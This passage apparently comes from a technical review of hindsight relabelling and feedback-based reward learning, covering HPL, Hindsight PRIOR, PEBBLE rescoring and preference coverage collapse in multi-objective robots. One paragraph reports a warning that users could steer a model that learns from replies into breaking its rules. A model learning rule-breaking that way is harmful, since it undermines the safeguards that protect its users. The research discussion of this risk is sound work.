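Yet a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often failed to prefer the repaired answer when acting as judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. On the damaged answers, the judge picked that version 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. On the real conversations, it did so only 34% and 54% of the time, respectively. These latter results are less certain because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed. The results for damaged answers don't have this weakness, and they suggest that win rates from a model judge can understate the value of users' feedback. RLHS would have the same problem if its simulated evaluator overlooked the relevant outcome.

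#### Replies that come too early

A user's next message often arrives before the consequences of the response. The television customer's first reply might be "Perfect, I'll take it", and training on that reply could make the model more likely to repeat the false claim. A customer who finds the fault a week later may complain to the shop and never return to the chat. Learning from replies therefore suits faults that users notice quickly, such as code that doesn't run, but it can have the same problem as immediate feedback when the consequences are slow to appear.

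Users don't always mention the faults they notice. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compares people's messages to a chatbot with the thoughts they recorded. Its 1,985 conversations yielded 1,000 training examples based on users' thoughts and only 450 based on their messages.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could deliberately steer a model that learns from their replies. In their simulations, a model adapted to one user's taste beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. The method can't distinguish a user who prefers short answers from one who rewards the model for breaking its rules, so the model could learn to break them just as quickly.

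### When a good outcome was luck

A tenant who follows response D and unscrews the valve with the heating on might escape unharmed and thank the assistant. A rating given in hindsight would then reward dangerous advice. A simulator can at least replay the same advice many times, but a real user reports only one outcome.

Collecting more outcomes doesn't solve the problem if each label records only which response did better. Suppose some advice saves a customer $10 nine times in ten and costs $500 the tenth time. It loses $41 on average, but it wins 90% of hindsight comparisons with advice that saves nothing. A Bradley-Terry model would therefore score it about 2.2 higher, and more comparisons would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The evaluator needs to see many possible outcomes of the same advice before giving one judgement.

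#### Hindsight Preference Learning

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studied how luck distorts the rewards for individual steps. An ordinary reward model for control tasks adds up the rewards of all the steps in a trajectory and fits the totals to people's comparisons. If a gamble succeeds and people prefer the trajectory, the model assigns some of the credit to the decision to gamble.

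In their example, a gamble ends well 10% of the time and badly 90% of the time, while a safe choice always earns 0. The labelled comparisons happen to include more good endings than bad ones, so the gamble can look better than it is. Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL) separates the choice from its result:

1. Train a model on unlabelled trajectories to compress the next k steps into a short code, and to predict which codes are likely after a given action.
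2. Fit a reward r(state, action | code) to the labelled comparisons, using the code for what really followed.
3. For every step in the unlabelled data, sample several likely codes and average their rewards.
4. Train the policy on these averages.

If the gamble is worth 1 when it ends well and −1 when it ends badly, its average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the safe choice is better. In 500 runs, the ordinary model overvalued the gamble almost half the time, while HPL reliably gave the safe choice the higher reward. Both models predicted every label correctly, so their accuracy on the comparisons did not reveal the ordinary model's error.

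HPL corrects for how often each outcome occurs but not for how much it matters. In the example of the $500 loss, the frequencies were right from the start, but the labels didn't include the size of the loss, so averaging can't recover it.

HPL's clearest gain on simulated control tasks was in using human annotators' comparisons to train a robot hand to turn a pen. It scored 70.9, against 14.1 for the ordinary reward model and 36.4 for imitating the preferred trajectories. On one walking dataset, however, the ordinary reward model scored 69.5 and HPL scored 64.1. On tasks where Gao and colleagues varied the number of labelled comparisons, HPL stayed ahead with both few and many labels.

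#### Hindsight PRIOR

A comparison of two long trajectories doesn't show which steps decided it. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, assume that people attend to the steps that best predict what happens later. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a transformer as a world model and reads off its attention weights, which measure how much each step contributes to predicting the next state. It then adds a second term to the reward model's loss:

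loss = preference loss + λ · average of (r_t − α_t · G)²,

where r_t is the predicted reward for step t, α_t is the step's attention weight and G is the predicted total for the trajectory. If the total is 10 and three steps have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the loss pulls their rewards towards 2, 5 and 3.

The main baseline was *PEBBLE* (2021), the method that Hindsight PRIOR extends. On a scale where 1 equals a policy trained on the true reward, Hindsight PRIOR averaged 0.66 on robot-arm tasks and 0.59 on locomotion tasks, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for *PEBBLE*. In some tasks, Hindsight PRIOR reached 80% success with half as many labels. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than *PEBBLE* did with none wrong. Spreading the reward evenly over the steps brought little or no improvement, so the attention weights contributed to the gains.

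However, these experiments can't show that the weights match human attention, because a program produced the labels by comparing total rewards. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that people may care about different steps from those the world model gives most weight. Hindsight PRIOR and HPL are best seen as forerunners of later work on language agents, such as *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), which turns later events into feedback on each turn and matched or beat GRPO with an eighth as many runs.

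### Rescoring stored experience

The later information can also be a better reward model. In *PEBBLE*, an agent practises while people compare its trajectories, and the reward model improves as their labels arrive. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Each step is stored with the reward the model gave it at the time, which may now be out of date.

Suppose an early reward model gives a robot 2 points for leaning on a door, and a later one, trained on more comparisons, gives it −1. If half the stored examples carry each score, the agent learns a value of 0.5, which matches neither model. As new experience replaces old, the average drifts towards −1, so the training target keeps moving even after the reward model has settled. Errors also build up, because the agent estimates the total of all future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error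 of 1 at every step can become an error of 100 in that total. The policy then favours the actions that the estimate overvalues most.

*PEBBLE* rescores its whole buffer of past steps each time the reward model changes, so that all the training data reflect the same judgement. This takes some computation but no new labels or interaction with the environment. The latest reward model can still be wrong, and its mistakes immediately affect every stored step.

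Language models trained with PPO or GRPO are less exposed to outdated scores, because they usually learn from fresh responses and soon discard them. The problem returns when developers reuse old responses along with their scores, or keep DPO pairs that an earlier reward model labelled. If the new reward model reverses the order of a pair, the stored label should be reversed too. Rescoring could also apply what a few customers discover to other conversations. Once a reward model has been trained on complaints about televisions to penalise claims that the listing doesn't support, it can lower the score of every old conversation with such a claim, including those where the customer never wrote back.

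## When relabelling narrows what a model learns

Relabelled data describe what a model did, which may differ greatly from what people want it to do. Suppose users ask for radiator instructions in anything from three to eight steps, and the policy always writes eight. Relabelling would turn every failure into a correct answer to a request for eight steps. If a developer trained on these examples alone, the policy could fit them perfectly while ignoring the number in the prompt. Every label would be accurate, but the examples would cover only the request that the policy could already satisfy.

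The most detailed study of this problem, *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026), uses simulated robots with several objectives. Here "preference" means a weighting of those objectives, such as 70% speed and 30% saving energy, rather than a person's choice between two responses. The policy takes the weighting as an input and should adjust its behaviour to match it. The researchers found that relabelling past attempts with the weighting the robot seemed to achieve often made the policy worse across much of the range of weightings. They call this failure preference coverage collapse.

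### Why a robot can't reach a weighting

Hindsight experience replay works because a robot that misses one position has still reached another. A weighting of rewards can't be reached in this way, because the robot always earns some reward for speed and some for saving energy, and no ratio between them counts as success.

Relabelling treats the ratio between a run's scores as the run's goal. Suppose one run earns 3 for speed and 6 for saving energy, so it is relabelled with a weighting of one-third speed and two-thirds energy. Another run earns 9 for speed and 5 for saving energy. Under the first run's weighting, the first run scores (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 6) = 5, while the second scores (1/3 × 9) + (2/3 × 5), or about 6.3. The first run is therefore a poor example even of the weighting it was given.

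Bonin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps. Suppose it earns 9 for speed and 1 for saving energy before it falls. Its achieved weighting is 90% speed, whatever weighting was requested, although a robot that stayed upright could earn far more on both objectives. The recomputed rewards are correct, so the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward, gets valid training on the 90% weighting. But if most attempts end in the same fall, the critic gets hardly any training on other weightings.

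### Nineteen settings out of 36

Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms that learn from stored experience. Two of them, CAPQL and GPI-PD, are published methods that differ in how they update the policy and how they choose which weightings to train on. The other two are variants that each change one of these components. The researchers trained each algorithm in nine environments with two or three objectives, giving 36 settings, usually with 16 random seeds each. The main measure was expected utility, the policy's weighted reward averaged over the range of weightings.

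Relabelling harmed 19 settings, improved one and had no clear effect on the other 16. A setting counted as harmed if utility fell by at least half a standard deviation and the confidence interval excluded zero. The largest fall was 4.0 standard deviations, with GPI-PD on the cheetah, a running robot. Relabelling harmed a hopper with three objectives under all four algorithms and had no clear effect on a humanoid robot under any. The only improvement was with GPI-PD on the ant, a four-legged robot, where utility rose from 108 to 124.

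These results already exclude a fault in the usual relabelling formula, which replaces negative rewards with zero before it computes the weighting. An energy penalty is always negative, so its weight is always zero. A fast run with rewards of 40 for speed and −10 for energy would get a weighting of 100% speed, as would a slow, economical run with rewards of 20 and −1. On four tasks with such penalties, 86% to 100% of the relabelled weightings put all the weight on one objective or split it equally.

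The corrected formula rescales each objective between its lowest and highest values. If speed ranges from 0 to 80 and energy from −20 to 0, the fast run gets equal weights and the slow run gets 21% speed and 79% energy. With CAPQL, the correction removed the harm on a two-objective version of the ant. Results for a walking robot were still 2.2 standard deviations worse, and the two-objective hopper, which has no negative objective to clip, did badly with either formula.

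### What caused the harm

Label noise does not seem to explain most of the loss. A weighting computed from a single step is a poor guide to a whole run, but computing it from all the rewards that followed recovered only 7% of the loss on the two-objective hopper. The critic's prediction errors were also smaller with relabelled weightings than with the requested ones in 34 of the 36 settings, whereas noisy labels should have made them larger.

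Early falls explain more of the hopper's loss. Relabelling only attempts that lasted at least 200 steps recovered 61% of it. Early falls can't be the whole cause, though, because the cheetah and a swimming robot were among the worst affected, and their attempts never end early.

The team also varied how CAPQL stored, grouped and discarded past steps. None of these choices did measurable harm in two environments with 16 seeds each, although several comparisons were too imprecise to rule out an effect of half a standard deviation. Relabelling with random weightings did no clear harm either, which suggests that the damage comes from the narrow range of achieved weightings rather than from relabelling itself.

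The strongest evidence comes from varying the share of steps that CAPQL relabelled on the two-objective hopper. The table shows the change in expected utility, in standard deviations.

| Share relabelled | Change in utility |
|---|---|
| 25% | +0.15 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −3.48 |

Relabelling did severe harm only when almost no step kept its requested weighting. The paper describes the relabelled copy as stored alongside the original, but then the relabelled share could never reach 100%, so the main experiments seem to have replaced the originals. Hindsight experience replay normally keeps both. A developer who added one relabelled copy of each step would have a relabelled share of 50%, and at that share the hopper did as well as without relabelling. This threshold comes from one algorithm in one environment and may differ elsewhere.

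#### Abandoned weightings

Bonin and colleagues measure the collapse by the share of weightings for which the policy achieves less than 90% of the utility it would have achieved without relabelling. If the ordinary policy scores 100 under some weighting, that weighting counts as abandoned when the relabelled policy scores 85, but not when it scores 95. This share, which they call abandoned preference mass, averaged 69% in the harmed settings.

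They also estimated how many distinct trade-offs each policy offers. The average fell from 2.6 to 1.9, but this number was a poor guide to the harm because a policy can offer varied trade-offs that are all bad. With CAPQL on the two-objective hopper, the trade-offs stayed varied even though the policy had abandoned every weighting.

Abandoned preference mass tracked the harm much better, with a correlation of −0.73 with the change in utility. This supports the theory less strongly than it seems to, because both numbers come from the same scores, as Bonin and colleagues acknowledge. The hopper result also looks more like general failure than narrowing to one range of preferences. Stronger evidence is that in three of four badly harmed settings, utility held up near the achieved weighting and fell steeply elsewhere.

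### Mixing the requested and achieved weightings

The proposed repair moves each weighting only a quarter of the way towards the achieved one:

new weighting = 0.75 · requested + 0.25 · achieved.

Suppose the hopper achieves 90% speed on every attempt. A request for 20% speed becomes 0.75 · 20 + 0.25 · 90 = 37.5%, with the other 62.5% on energy. A request for 80% speed becomes 82.5%. Full relabelling would turn both into 90%, whereas mixing keeps them 45 points apart. The range still shrinks somewhat, because even a request for no weight on speed would become 22.5%. The critic would therefore get no direct training on the most energy-saving weightings.

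With the same 25% in every setting, mixing led 16 of the 19 harmed settings to recover. A setting counted as recovered if it regained at least 70% of the lost utility or ended up statistically equivalent to training without relabelling. In the other three, the original harm was only about 0.6 standard deviations, too small to measure recovery reliably. Mixing also cut the share of abandoned weightings from 69% to 6% and increased the gain on the ant from 1.0 to 2.4 standard deviations. However, one setting that full relabelling had not affected became worse by 0.7 standard deviations.

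Another fix was to discard relabelled steps with large prediction errors. This recovered 62% of GPI-PD's loss on the cheetah and the swimmer, while mixing recovered 87% and 117% respectively. The results fit the explanation that the range of weightings matters more than noise in the labels.

In most of the settings where relabelling did harm, mixing only restored performance to what it was without relabelling, so those results don't show that relabelling was worth doing. Relabelling half the steps might work equally well and would be even simpler, but Bonin and colleagues tested that only on the hopper.

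### Hindsight Preference Replay

Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) had earlier reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They added relabelled copies to CAPQL's stored data. Some copies had a weighting computed from the run's total rewards, and others had one drawn at random from near the requested weighting. They tested this in six simulated environments with five seeds each. Expected utility rose in four environments, and hypervolume, which measures the quality and range of the trade-offs the policy offers, rose in five. Expected utility on the humanoid rose from 323 to 1,613, but hypervolume on the cheetah fell from 8.7 million to 6.0 million.

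The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hindsight Preference Replay preserves the range of weightings by keeping the original steps, using relabelled copies for 30% to 70% of each training batch, and drawing many of the new weightings from near the requested ones. Shianifar and colleagues also warn that naive relabelling can harm learning when objectives conflict strongly, and in such cases they reject weightings that fit a run's rewards poorly.

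The humanoid result is harder to explain, because Bonin and colleagues found no clear effect on that task with the same base algorithm. Shianifar and colleagues trained for twice as long, and their gain appeared late, so training time may explain some of the difference.

However, Hindsight Preference Replay may have the same fault when rewards are negative. It converts each total reward x to log(1 + exp(x)) before computing the weighting, which turns −10 into about 0.00005. A run with a large energy penalty would therefore still get almost no weight on energy. *PD-MORL* (2022) avoids the problem by storing extra copies of its data with random weightings, to counter a bias towards overrepresented weightings.

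### Correcting for easy tasks

A better way to relabel is to ask which task a run did unusually well. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, point out that choosing the task with the highest reward would send most runs to the easiest task. They correct for this by making the probability of each label proportional to

P(task) · exp(R) / Z,

where R is the run's total reward on that task. Z adds up exp(reward) over all possible runs, so it is larger for easier tasks. In practice, they estimate it from a batch of stored experience.

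Suppose run 1 earns a reward of 10 on an easy task and 2 on a hard one, while run 2 earns 9 and 4. If each run is labelled with the task on which it earned the most, both get the easy label. If the batch contains only these two runs and the tasks are equally common, the corrected formula gives run 1 the easy label with probability 0.86 and run 2 the hard label with probability 0.77. Run 2 earned less on the hard task than on the easy one, but it earned more on the hard task than run 1.

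*Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) applies a similar idea to weightings. Its method tries many random tasks for each run and relabels the run with the one on which it ranks highest among earlier runs. This beat both training without relabelling and relabelling with random tasks in all five environments tested, including a cheetah with weights on speed, rotation, height and energy. It therefore seems possible to relabel weightings usefully if the label comes from comparing runs.

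A hopper that falls early would probably rank near the bottom under every weighting. The method would still give it the least bad label, so a developer should also set a minimum rank.

#### Goals of uneven difficulty

Relabelling with goals that a robot can reach avoids the problem of meaningless weightings, but the goals may still be mostly easy. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) describes this as a natural curriculum, in which early attempts should reach easy goals and later ones should come closer to the real goals as the policy improves. But *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) notes that the curriculum works only if learning about achieved goals generalises to the desired ones, which is unreliable across different tasks. Bonin and colleagues also cite evidence that hindsight experience replay does poorly when the goal is far from the starting point, which led other researchers to add intermediate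 goals.

A developer could avoid the skew by training on every goal at once. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, using 512 goals in the survival game Craftax, from collecting one piece of wood to making a diamond pickaxe. Having their network estimate values for all the goals together slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about one goal at a time.

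Wide coverage of goals improved performance on hard ones but sometimes reduced it on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues suggest that this was because the network had to divide its capacity among all the goals. Adding a second network that concentrates on the requested goal, with guidance from the first, produced good results on both hard and easy goals.

### What carries over to language models

Most prompts resemble goals more than weightings. For example, a response either has five steps or it doesn't, so relabelling can be accurate even if the resulting prompts are too similar. But a developer might let users set how much they care about correctness and brevity. A response that scores 2 for correctness and 6 for brevity would be relabelled with a weighting of 25% correctness. Another response with scores of 8 and 7 would be better under every weighting, so the first would be a bad example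 whatever its label. Bonin and colleagues tested only simulated robots, so we can only infer how much such labels would harm language models.

The available evidence on models that follow language instructions shows little sign of narrowing. In the microwave experiment from *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, some of the robot's relabelled attempts involved moving a mug. Even so, once the robot had learned to close the microwave door, it stopped reaching for the mug when given that instruction. Examples from midway through training also showed more varied behaviour than with GRPO, where the robot kept repeating the same failed approach.

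For text, *Replay Failures as Successes* reports that a Qwen3 model trained with replay stayed ahead of the original model as the number of attempts per prompt increased. If training had only concentrated the model on a few kinds of answer, the original model should have caught up.

#### Keeping the original data

Keeping the original prompts is common, but its benefit for language models is mostly inferred. *Replay Failures as Successes* and Bidirectional Preference Synthesis both keep them, and neither reports results without them.

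A record of the original failures is worth keeping even when the range of prompts is wide. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) notes that imitating relabelled runs treats each one purely as a success and discards the evidence that it missed its original goal.

*CoachSI* (2026) avoids accidental goals differently, by relabelling only successful attempts at tasks that the developers wanted the robot to learn. A language model coaches the robot through a task with intermediate instructions. The method then discards the failed attempts, replaces the coaching in the rest with the original task instruction, and mixes these relabelled attempts with human demonstrations.

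#### Limiting the relabelled share

Developers of language models have used a wide range of shares of relabelled data without testing them directly. *Replay Failures as Successes* replays two responses for every six original ones, so relabelled responses make up a quarter of the sample. But its published objective averages the two groups separately, which gives them equal total weight and makes each replayed response count three times as much as an original. The experiments varied which failures to replay but not how many. In Bidirectional Preference Synthesis, the ratio of about one reverse pair for every five forward pairs resulted from strict filtering and was not chosen for its effect on training.

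Kirtania and colleagues used relabelling to raise the share of successful runs behind their agent's knowledge base from half to about two-thirds. They argue that the remaining failures prevent overconfidence, but they don't compare other proportions.

The closest test comes from robots that take language instructions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* keeps the original GRPO objective, caps the relabelled part and gives it roughly equal weight. Relabelling groups with an average reward below 0.8 worked better than a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, so relabelling less was not always better. It also beat relabelling the same share of groups chosen at random, so which attempts were relabelled mattered as well as how many. The 50% that was safe for the hopper therefore shouldn't serve as a general limit.

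#### Matching real requests

Ding instructs AgentHER's relabeller to write plausible requests that match the original in complexity and style. This should help, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. Controls that shuffle the new prompts, like those for Bidirectional Preference Synthesis, show that each prompt should fit its response, but not whether the prompts as a whole should resemble what users ask.

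Two experiments support managing the difficulty of relabelled data. Hindsight Supervised Learning mostly did better when it gave more weight to harder goals. *Replay Failures as Successes* gradually shifts training towards responses that meet most of the original constraints. The rewritten prompts for these responses stay closest to the original prompts. Performance fell when the initial emphasis on meeting constraints was very weak or very strong, and the same intermediate value worked best across models.

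Neither tests whether the prompts should be as varied as real ones. A developer could test this by selecting relabelled examples so that their topics, lengths and constraints occur as often as in real requests, training a model on them, and comparing it with a model trained on the same number of unselected examples.
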